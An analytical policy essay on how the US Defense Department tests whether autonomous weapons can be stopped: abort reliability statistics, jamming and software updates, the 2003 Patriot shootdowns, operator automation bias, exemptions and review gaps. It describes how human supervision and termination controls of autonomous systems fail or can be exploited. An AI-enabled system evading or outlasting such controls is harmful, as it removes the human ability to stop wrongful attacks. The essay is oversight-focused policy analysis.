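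The directive uses the phrase "sufficient confidence" without giving either of the two numbers a statistical claim needs, the reliability and the confidence that the weapon reaches it. An official could truthfully report 95 percent confidence after 29 trials or after 2,995, but after 29 the evidence would still be compatible with nearly one abort in ten failing. The phrase also covers training and doctrine, to which the formula doesn't apply. Before formal development, reviewers must verify that test plans aim at a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. That would justify a stricter standard for a munition used over a town than for one used over open sea, but it doesn't specify whether use over the town requires 299 trials or 2,995.

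A test plan that allows no failures can reject good weapons. A munition whose abort works 99 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. Its developer will want to fix something and start again, which is reasonable if something was wrong. But a munition whose abort works only 90 percent of the time has about a 62 percent chance of completing at least one series of 29 without a failure if it is allowed twenty attempts. The engineer therefore needs a rule on restarts before the trials begin.

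Few armies will fly 2,995 test dives at a mock radar, so much of the evidence will have to come from simulation. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for simulation of infrequent and dangerous conditions. It also requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment. For a simulated abort, that includes the radio link and the crew. If the simulated command always arrives in half a second, more runs won't show what happens when it takes longer.

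### Jamming, terrain and new software

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the attacks in which crews will use the weapon. The directive is more specific about attack conditions than about time or reliability, since it mentions adaptive adversaries, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The engineer still has to choose the jammer's power and position, the terrain, the weather and how tired the crew should be.

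The test result can depend on these choices. Jamming may force the radio to repeat the command, which could make the fast link in the example as slow as the other one. A ridge may block the signal only near the bottom of the dive, when the abort command has to get through. In that case, 299 successful trials in a row over flat desert with no jammer would provide almost no evidence about the attack on the radar behind the ridge.

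An average over mixed conditions can mislead too. If 290 trials in clear conditions all succeed and five of ten trials under jamming fail, the overall success rate is 98.3 percent, even though the abort works only half the time under jamming. The engineer should set a required reliability for each set of conditions, which requires many trials. Testing three levels of jamming on three kinds of terrain, with 29 trials for each combination, takes 261 trials.

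An enemy may also learn to exploit the abort function. If munitions break off whenever a civilian vehicle appears, a radar crew can park an old van beside the radar. An enemy that can imitate the abort command can also stop an attack that way. Some trials should therefore include decoys and false commands, and others no civilian vehicle at all, so that the engineer can count how often the munition aborts without good reason.

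Trials completed before a software update may no longer be valid after it. The directive requires the Pentagon to test changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Each new operating state needs additional testing, and a change to the state transition matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. An update can make an abort too slow without changing the abort code. Suppose better guidance software steepens the dive and shortens it from ten seconds to eight. If a van stops four seconds into the dive, only four seconds remain for an abort that takes 5.5.

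The Range Commanders Council is stricter about updates. Once a range's safety office has approved the software of a flight termination system, the council's standard requires any modification to go through the same independent verification and validation as the original and to get the safety office's approval. That rule would be hard to apply in full to weapons that an army updates during a war. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms of AI-enabled weapons, and a program that issues an update every week can't fly 299 dives for each one. A workable compromise would be to repeat the simulated trials and fly a smaller live series after every update, with a full live series whenever the dive, the link or the abort function changes.

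### Writing down the result

By this stage the engineer can write a requirement for the example:

"If a civilian vehicle stops within fifty meters of the aim point with at least six seconds of the dive left, the munition shall turn away on the crew's command, without detonating, and shall not attack again without a new command. It shall do so in at least 90 percent of attacks, shown with 95 percent confidence, for each listed combination of jamming and terrain."

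The test takes the idea of a constraint, the duty to terminate and the hostile conditions from the directive. The engineer, developer or commander adds the numbers, the rule against attacking again and the choice of a crew command over an automatic cutoff.

The record of each trial should contain the times at which the van stopped, the crew member pressed the button, the munition received the command and the turn began. A record of only "pass" or "fail" would not show whether a bad link or a slow crew had caused a failure. Testers should also record the software version and the conditions, and keep the records of failed and abandoned trials. The munition needs a recorder and a clock that agrees with the crew's, so the developer has to plan for the test while designing the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the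 same point about autonomous systems in general. It acknowledges that testers in traditional programs have often had little part in developing the requirements.

### Standards that contain figures

The range standard requires a reliability of 0.999, with a 95 percent lower confidence bound. Showing this with the trial formula alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure for every flight termination system. The Range Commanders Council instead treats the requirement as met if the developer follows its design rules, passes its component tests and runs confidence tests on the whole system before flight. An older American launch regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), set the same figure and required an analysis using a statistically valid model that included the effects of storage, transport and handling. In both cases 0.999 is a *predicted* reliability, which rests partly on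 engineering judgment.

Several of the design rules require duplication and separation. No single fault may stop the system from working, and a failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not disable it. Two independent receivers that each work 97 percent of the time have a combined reliability of 99.91 percent, since both fail in 9 cases out of 10,000. Showing 97 percent for one receiver takes only 99 trials without a failure. But the calculation assumes that the receivers fail independently, and one jammer can block both at once. The argument therefore doesn't hold for the crew's munition in attacks on a defended radar unless its two abort paths work in different ways, for example a radio command and an onboard camera.

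The 0.999 figure also covers only the equipment, not the chance that a safety officer fails to notice an errant missile or decides too late. A munition whose termination system meets the range standard could still hit the van in the slow-link case.

The ranges also have strict rules about lost links. They require a drone that flies on autopilot to have a dedicated radio link for termination, and if it loses that link, it must end up in a condition that keeps it inside the evacuated area. The 2023 directive has no such rule for weapons, because breaking off an attack on a radar may lead to the loss of the aircraft that the radar is tracking, which is far worse than losing a test.

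Civilian launch rules don't require the same reliability of every flight safety system. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) distinguishes "highly reliable" systems from "reduced reliability" ones. For the second kind, it calls for a program-specific document in which the developer explains how it will comply and gives design and test details for each component.

Other standards set levels of care for software development instead of a success rate. *Computing System Safety* (2021), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, asks applicants to list every computing item that affects safety, set requirements for each according to how critical it is, and follow a development process. The Pentagon's directive requires developers to follow Military Standard 882E for system safety. That standard has software control categories, but the directive doesn't assign an abort function to any of them.

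For the munition, grading by criticality would mean that engineers review and test the abort code much harder than, for example, the code that compresses the video. But the compression code is also critical if it delays the picture by a second, because the crew then sees the van a second late. Grading is useful because engineers can do it before the first flight and it catches faults that trials might miss. However, a commander can't use it to predict how many aborts in a hundred will succeed.

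### What the Pentagon's test manuals ask for

The operational test manual of December 2024 comes closer to addressing the timing problem than the directive does. It requires the Department of Defense's operational testers to evaluate how quickly a system responds to its user, how often it performs unintended tasks, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time to prevent unintended results. These measurements would fill most of the rows in the timing table. The manual also requires testers to evaluate systems against the ethical principles, including the one on disengaging or deactivating systems that misbehave.

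Its most direct reference to stopping a system concerns weapons and other systems already in the field. Test organizations must support monitoring, "such as automated alert or disengage systems", and the ability to return to earlier software or safer modes if performance becomes a problem. This instruction is addressed to testers, so it doesn't oblige a developer to install an abort function.

The manual's procedures set no abort time or reliability figure. Test plans must satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies, so a tester looking for a threshold must return to the directive's phrase "sufficient confidence". The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature. If the munition's software learned to dive that way, its testers would have to find procedures elsewhere.

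Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 cover testing during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists teamwork between people and machines, and behavior that emerges unexpectedly, among the areas that testers should examine early to avoid costly rework. According to the guidebook for autonomous systems, published in September, requirements for autonomous behavior are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and the department's measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together aren't yet mature. Testing the noticing and deciding steps requires those measures.

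The September guidebook also adopts a useful principle from the Political Declaration, that testers must examine a system's most dangerous uses as well as its most common ones to minimize accidents. By that standard, the trials should include a van that appears late in a dive, even though this may be rare. The guidebook has chapters on testing failure paths and on runtime assurance, a technique in which a simple, trusted monitor takes over when complex software leaves set bounds. However, the section of the directive that it reprints as the policy on testing doesn't repeat the termination clause. An engineer who worked from that section alone could write an otherwise thorough test plan that never includes an attempt to stop the munition. Programs may also decline to follow the guidebook, since it is only advice.

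### Should a general policy contain numbers?

Apart from the variety of weapons, figures should stay out of a directive because a published cutoff would help the enemy. If a radar crew knows that munitions abort for any vehicle that appears at least six seconds before impact, it can time a truck's arrival to stop the strike. A fixed minimum may also rule out a weapon that is safer than the one it would replace. If a munition aborts nine times in ten when a van appears, a rule requiring 99 percent would send the artillery crew back to shells, which can't be aborted at all. Developers also tend to design to a number, so a six-second rule could produce many weapons that need 5.9 seconds to abort.

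These are good objections to a single public figure for every weapon, but they are much weaker against a rule that each program set its own figures in advance and have somebody approve them. The figures could stay classified. Officials who saw a reliability of 90 percent could still approve the munition because it is better than shells, and limit where crews may use it.

The range standard already works roughly like this. Its general requirements are binding, and most contain no numbers. It also gives detailed solutions, many with figures, which apply unless the range safety office accepts an alternative that meets the same requirement. A developer who can't meet a requirement may ask for a waiver, but must explain why, describe the effect on safety and submit a plan for meeting the requirement by the time the waiver expires. The council discourages permanent waivers. One standard can therefore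 cover very different vehicles, from target drones to space launchers, and include figures without imposing the same ones on all of them.

The arrangement depends on who approves the figures. On a range, the missile's owner proposes a solution and the safety office decides whether it is good enough. Directive 3000.09 makes senior officials responsible for establishing minimum thresholds and testable requirements, but the termination clause doesn't require a program to have a cutoff they have approved. A developer with the slow link could then choose a cutoff of eight seconds, pass every trial, and deliver a munition that nobody can stop when the van arrives with six seconds left.

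## Whether a supervising operator can stop a weapon in time

The timing example assumed a crew member would need 3.5 seconds to notice the van and decide to abort. That is a reasonable guess for an alert person who is watching one munition and half expects trouble. The directive's operator-supervised category assumes more broadly that people who can intervene will do so before the damage becomes unacceptable. Some of the best evidence on that assumption comes from the Patriot, an American air-defense system whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

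*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot's two firing modes. John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In automatic mode, the Patriot is therefore close to what the directive now calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

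### A minute to decide

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A radar symbol then indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The system sent the object an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, within its rules of engagement.

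The Patriot crew had a minute, ten times as long as the munition's crew had when the van stopped, but everything it could see supported the wrong identification. The missile symbol came from software whose criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio.

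The inquiry found that the crew's training was one of the causes. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British summary doesn't specify the firing mode. It uses "autonomous" only to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, and it describes the crew as launching the missile. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the crew did authorize the launch, the case is stronger evidence against relying on a supervisor's veto, because requiring a person's approval before firing is a stronger safeguard and it still didn't prevent the shootdown.

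### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so it could not engage until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

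US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Having more supervisors did little to help when they all relied on the same kind of faulty information.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged an F/A-18. Either way, the Patriot could abort a missile in flight and nobody aborted this one, so testing the abort function by itself would not have revealed the problem.

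The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the conditions, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, operators would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

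### Almost five minutes

The problem persisted beyond the 2003 software. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea, about a minute apart, after its crew mistook them for Houthi missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship's captain had decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement, but it shows how long a stop order can take.

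When USS Gettysburg fired on Navy aircraft, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. An order in the first minute might have saved the second crew from being shot at. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the sailors on watch didn't know their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty.

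### What experiments add

Accident reports can't show how often supervisors make the right decision, because nobody investigates the engagements that a crew correctly stopped. Experiments can at least measure how readily people accept a machine's advice. Researchers call relying on that advice too much automation bias, and rejecting it without good reason algorithm aversion.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to classify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy. In some rounds, participants received no advice. In the others, a "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

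Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases, and the civilians in 11.6 percent. (The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, in a similar ratio.) In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the civilians followed an algorithm's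 wrong advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that military education may help.

The cadets' training in AI may not explain the difference. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who can do the task have less reason to change their answers. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

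The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, 8.5 percent of the time against 4.6 percent. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory, a test record is a good reason to trust a system, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The Patriot crews had also learned to rely on a system's reputation, which misled them on the two occasions when doubt would have mattered.

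Neither study's results transfer directly to a weapon crew. The participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator starts from the system's classification and has to find a reason to reject it, so the experiments probably understate reliance on machines. The participants also hadn't spent hours watching an empty sky. In the email that prompted the Army's later study of the shootdowns, a general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The experiments are better evidence of the effect of skill and background on judgment than of the share of bad attacks a trained crew would stop.

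Reliability can make supervision harder, because an operator has little reason to check the next attack by a weapon that has always been right. Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

### Ten weapons, one operator

Even a supervisor with perfect judgment can run out of time. If each decision to stop or allow an attack takes five seconds and ten munitions attack within twenty seconds, one operator can review only four of the attacks. If one munition has chosen an ambulance and the operator picks which attacks to review at random, the chance of reviewing that attack is 40 percent. If the operator recognizes an ambulance nine times in ten, the chance of stopping the attack is 36 percent.

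Spreading the work helps, but the number of people depends heavily on when the attacks begin.

| Situation | Operators | Attacks reviewed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attacks, twenty seconds available for decisions | 1 | 4 |
| The same attacks | 3 | 10, with no time to spare |
| Ten ten-second dives that begin together, with the last two seconds needed for the command and the turn | 1 | 1 |
| The same dives | 10 | 10 |

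In the last two rows, each operator has eight seconds, which is time for one decision. Going by average workload, three operators would be enough, but they would miss seven of the ten dives.

A single command that aborts all ten attacks would need only one decision, but it would give up nine good attacks to stop a bad one. An operator may hesitate to do that when the information is uncertain. The software could instead flag the attacks it rates with the least confidence. If it flagged two of the ten, the operator would need ten seconds and have time for both. This works if the software can identify when it is likely to be wrong. The Tornado met all the criteria for a missile, so there may have been nothing to flag.

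### What self-termination can do instead

Ten munitions can check their own limits at the same time, without waiting for an operator. Self-termination is therefore much better suited to large numbers of munitions than operator intervention when the limits concern time, map boundaries or the number of attacks.

An automatic abort might have helped in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a Tornado and an F/A-18, if engineers had chosen the right condition. A rule that the Patriot abort a missile whenever the target's track stops matching its classification could have saved the Tornado, provided that its flight path changed before impact. For the F/A-18, the missile could have aborted if the object its seeker found was moving at a different speed from the ballistic missile it was meant to hit. Either rule could also abort an intercept of a real missile that maneuvers or breaks up.

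Automatic checks can share the software's mistakes, so if ten munitions mistake ambulances for launchers, their own checks may not catch the error. A person who sees the first one hit an ambulance can stop the other nine if the attacks are far enough apart. That gap may be very short, as it was before the Gettysburg's second missile.

### The case for an imperfect supervisor

Supporters of human supervision can accept most of this and still want a person at the console. If a weapon picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and its operator stops 30 percent of those errors, the rate of wrong attacks falls to 0.7 in 1,000, sparing some people who would otherwise be hit.

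The gain lasts only if nobody relaxes other safeguards because a person is watching. If a commander accepts looser target criteria that raise the weapon's errors to 1.5 in 1,000, the same operator reduces them to 1.05, slightly more than the stricter weapon makes alone. Operators can also add errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

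The stronger argument for automatic fire is that when many missiles arrive together, a slower procedure may mean no defense at all. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that operators who insist on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board also thought heavy missile attacks would need a design like the Patriot's. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft, and luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived, but Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the fight because such missiles often leave too little time to ask for authorization.

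The lack of time to respond justifies automatic fire during a saturation attack, but not leaving a weapon in automatic mode all day under a sky full of friendly aircraft, as in Iraq. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed ships and bases against saturation attacks. Supervision is a weak reason for this exemption because a supervisor has the least time to intervene during such attacks. The exemption may still be sensible, since the alternative is to be hit.

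### What "ability to intervene" would have to specify

A requirement for operator intervention is testable only if it limits how many simultaneous attacks one person may supervise and how closely together they may begin. It also needs to specify whether the weapon fires when nobody reviews an attack. Two weapons can have identical screens and buttons, but if an overworked operator doesn't respond, a weapon that requires approval will hold fire, while one that requires only the absence of an objection will fire.

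The operator needs information from a source other than the weapon's own classification, such as other radars connected by data link, and a warning when that source fails. The requirement should name who may order a stop. Commands should be hard to misunderstand, and an order to get ready should not cause a missile to launch.

The trial has to include the crew. Testers could feed false targets into a working console and count how many of the resulting engagements the crew stops in time and how many genuine threats it wrongly lets through. Crews who expect a false target every few minutes will do better than they would in war, so testers might insert only one in each four-hour watch. By the formula used for the munition's abort trials, stopping the engagement for all 29 of 29 false targets would support a success rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. That would take 116 hours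 on watch for each level of load, which is a lot of crew time but costs much less than live firings.

Developers need these figures early. The conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an Americans for Responsible Innovation report that calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Some changes are still possible after fielding, and the Army did change Patriot training and its approval chain after 2003. But the standby rule, also introduced in the field, failed because returning a launcher to ready in automatic mode still caused it to fire.

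## How the Pentagon checks its own weapons

A developer who needs figures early could reasonably expect the officials who approve the weapon to provide them. Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, some weapons need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. Others go through the ordinary acquisition process. The table tracks a weapon that the department develops itself.

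| Step | Who decides | Check on termination |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | In practice, the service or agency that wants the weapon | None |
| Exemption from senior review | The same, with a written record | None specified |
| Review before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Reviewers verify that the design meets the termination clause |
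| Testing | The service's testers, with the Pentagon's test office overseeing some programs | Tests must support "sufficient confidence" in the clause |
| Review before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, Vice Chairman | Procedures "to activate and deactivate system functions" |
| Monitoring | The service, with the test and research offices | None specified |

### One clause, two checklists

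The artillery crew's munition chooses which radar to attack, so it is an autonomous weapon. An abort button might also make it operator-supervised, but the munition still needs senior review because attacking a radar behind a ridge isn't one of the exempt defensive tasks.

For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision that opens full-scale engineering. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Prototypes that fly only in tests and exercises don't need senior approval, but a prototype that a unit takes into operations counts as fielded.

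One of the seven items on the development checklist repeats the termination clause almost word for word, and reviewers verify that the munition "is designed to" meet it. The fielding checklist, which also has seven items, does not repeat the clause. Its closest item covers procedures for activating and deactivating functions, which need not work in flight.

Suppose the development reviewers approved a munition whose software was supposed to break off an attack when a ninety-minute time limit ran out, but later trials show that it ignores the limit whenever it is chasing a moving truck. The fielding reviewers could still check off the item on deactivation. The checklist doesn't require anyone to ask about the time limit, though one of the reviewers may well do so, and the test office has a representative on the working group that supports them.

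The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive had the same gap, which remained after a rewrite that added items to both lists. The drafters may have thought of termination as a design matter, which makes some sense because a radio receiver is hard to add to a finished munition. But a design document can establish only that a munition *should* obey its time limit. Evidence that it does comes from trials, most of which take place between the two reviews.

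The gap could matter more for weapons that the Pentagon buys ready-made. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon "to be developed and then fielded by DoD". A munition bought complete from a company or an ally therefore seems to need only the fielding review, since it has no development left to approve. If so, no senior official would have to verify the termination clause.

A new version of an approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Removing the radio receiver to make room for a bigger battery formally changes none of these, so it may not trigger a review, even though the crew can no longer call the munition back.

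### Does the general testing duty close the gap?

The termination clause is largely binding because it is part of the directive's general policy, which applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The military services must test "in accordance with" the paragraph that contains the clause, and may support only weapons that meet the directive's standards. A munition that exceeds its time limit therefore breaches the directive even if it meets every item on the fielding checklist.

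It is less certain that anyone would catch the breach. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programs and others designated for its oversight, and evaluates whether those weapons have met testing standards. The directive describes that evaluation in terms of minimizing failures and doesn't mention termination, but it defines failure broadly enough to cover a cutoff that doesn't trigger, so a diligent tester would check for that. A small munitions program outside the office's oversight depends on its own service's testers.

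The fielding checklist also sets a weaker requirement for reliability than for some other qualities. Tests must "have demonstrated" that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly, but they need only "assess" its reliability, and an assessment can find that reliability is poor. Reviewers would presumably reject a munition that exceeded its limit in half of its trials, but the checklist sets no threshold, so they would have to judge whether a 3 percent failure rate is acceptable.

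The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared the Pentagon's weapons testing policies with those of leading companies. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Pentagon's policies were not fully consistent with practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles, and the services' own policies generally added little. The Pentagon accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. The audit covered weapons testing in general and doesn't show that abort functions go untested. But a developer who brings in testers late may find that the munition has no recorder to show when it received an abort command.

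The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would also cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unless Congress rejects the cut, the office will probably have to oversee fewer programs or examine each one less closely, and it could easily drop checks that no list requires.

### Exempt because somebody can stop it

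An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from senior review if it defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people. The exemption is based partly on the operators' ability to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, so someone should confirm that they can.

Suppose a launcher at a base fires two seconds after its software selects an incoming drone, and its interceptor takes ten seconds to arrive. An operator who needs four seconds to notice a mistake, decide and send the command can abort the interceptor in flight. If a gun replaces the launcher and its shells arrive one second after it fires, the first burst lands three seconds after selection, before the operator can stop it, even with the same screen and button. Unless the damage from one burst is acceptable, the gun doesn't meet the definition of an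 operator-supervised weapon.

The directive doesn't require anyone to do this arithmetic. It makes the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment responsible for acquisition guidance under which programs must document that an exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. The document records how the department *intends* to use the weapon. The directive doesn't specify who signs it or what evidence it must contain. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when the service or agency requests advice. The directive's flow chart has a box for whether a weapon is operator-supervised, but none for how to determine that.

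Exempt weapons must still undergo testing, and the termination clause still applies to them. But the clause allows a weapon to end an engagement by itself, and only the glossary mentions operators' ability to intervene. The closest requirement in testing policy is to show that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A service could therefore test everything the clause covers without measuring how long an operator takes to intervene.

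The arrangement is therefore somewhat circular. The gun should go through senior review if operators can't stop it in time, but that review is where top officials would have examined whether operators can.

There is still a case for the exemption, because ships have carried automatic defensive guns for decades and sending every new version to three top officials would use up their time on familiar weapons. A lighter remedy would be to record in the exemption document how long operators took to stop the weapon in trials and how long they had.

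The newest exemption is harder to justify. It covers operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels and, unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, isn't limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon on a drone boat could be exempt from review even if it fires only at slow vessels that take ten minutes to approach. The operator would have more time to intervene, but there would be no urgency to justify automatic fire, and the defending side would risk only equipment.

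Commanders must also keep an exempt weapon within its exempt uses. The base's launcher, for example, would need specific approval before a commander could move it forward to hunt for trucks.

### Waivers for urgent need

If a war begins and the Army wants the munition within weeks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review for "urgent military need". The 2012 waiver clause said that the two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs together could request a waiver. The 2023 version joins four officials with "or", so any one of them can request it.

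The 2012 waiver had an exception that required the legal review to go ahead anyway. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but on paper the services must still conduct legal reviews of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. That duty is in a separate paragraph, and the waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it. The Pentagon General Counsel's part in coordinating the legal review may lapse, however, for weapons that would have gone to the senior officials.

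A waiver lifts the two checklists but, on its face, not the general policy, so the termination clause still applies to a waived munition. The waiver does remove the only review in which senior officials must verify compliance, leaving that task to the service that urgently requested the weapon. The service may still test well despite the rush, particularly if its own troops will be near the munition.

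The directive doesn't require waivers to expire, or waived weapons to go through senior review once the emergency has passed. It also doesn't require the department to publish how many weapons it has approved, rejected or waived. Congress can demand these figures by law, but the directive itself doesn't show whether the termination requirement has ever delayed a weapon.

### Who was to supply the numbers

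The directive divides the work of making its requirements testable. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees both the work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability and the testable requirements for all non-AI parts of a weapon. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer helps make the AI ethics principles testable and issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.

An abort relies on both conventional engineering, in the munition's radio and flight controls, and AI, in the camera software that recognizes a van. Whether the munition turns away in six seconds depends on both, and on the crew. One office could approve the radio and another the camera software without anyone setting a limit on the total time an abort takes.

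The department has published useful material since 2023, including the test manual and guidebooks. The chief AI officer's Responsible AI Division has also produced a Responsible AI Toolkit, according to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's head. No public document appears to set the minimum thresholds. They could be classified, but if they existed by September 2025, they had not fixed the untestable requirements that the Pentagon described in its guidebook that month.

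The Pentagon placed its chief AI officer under the research under secretary in August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The officer had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Having both halves of the job under one official could make it easier to agree on a single figure for an abort. But the under secretary, who is in charge of the thresholds and takes part in approving autonomous weapons before development, now also oversees the office that promotes AI adoption.

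The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring. The council through which Pentagon organizations discuss responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter when GAO reported.

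These shortages affect weapon reviews because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, and both checklists include that requirement. Reviewers therefore have to check weapons against a plan the department has not finished carrying out. In April 2026, 29 of its 64 efforts were incomplete.

### Ten projects

GAO also surveyed ten Pentagon organizations in the summer of 2025 about one AI project each. The projects included weapons as well as tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarizes the answers.

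| Subject | Answers from the ten organizations |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the responsible-AI tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |

The four projects without requirements matching the tenets are a bigger concern than the six that identified risks, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some. The department uses the tenets to put its ethics principles into practice, and one of those principles is the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. A project that never turned the tenets into requirements may therefore have no requirement for stopping the system. This is an inference, because the published answers don't cover termination specifically, and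 some of the projects were at an early stage.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and "weren't rules", in the words of KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The tenets carry more weight for weapons because the directive is linked to the 2022 plan, which is organized around them.

Weapons that need senior review must have a monitoring regime in place before fielding, to catch changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon. Monitoring could show, for example, that an abort function no longer works because the enemy has bought better jammers. Three project offices didn't know whether monitoring would continue. If their projects were weapons that needed senior review, they would not be ready for it.

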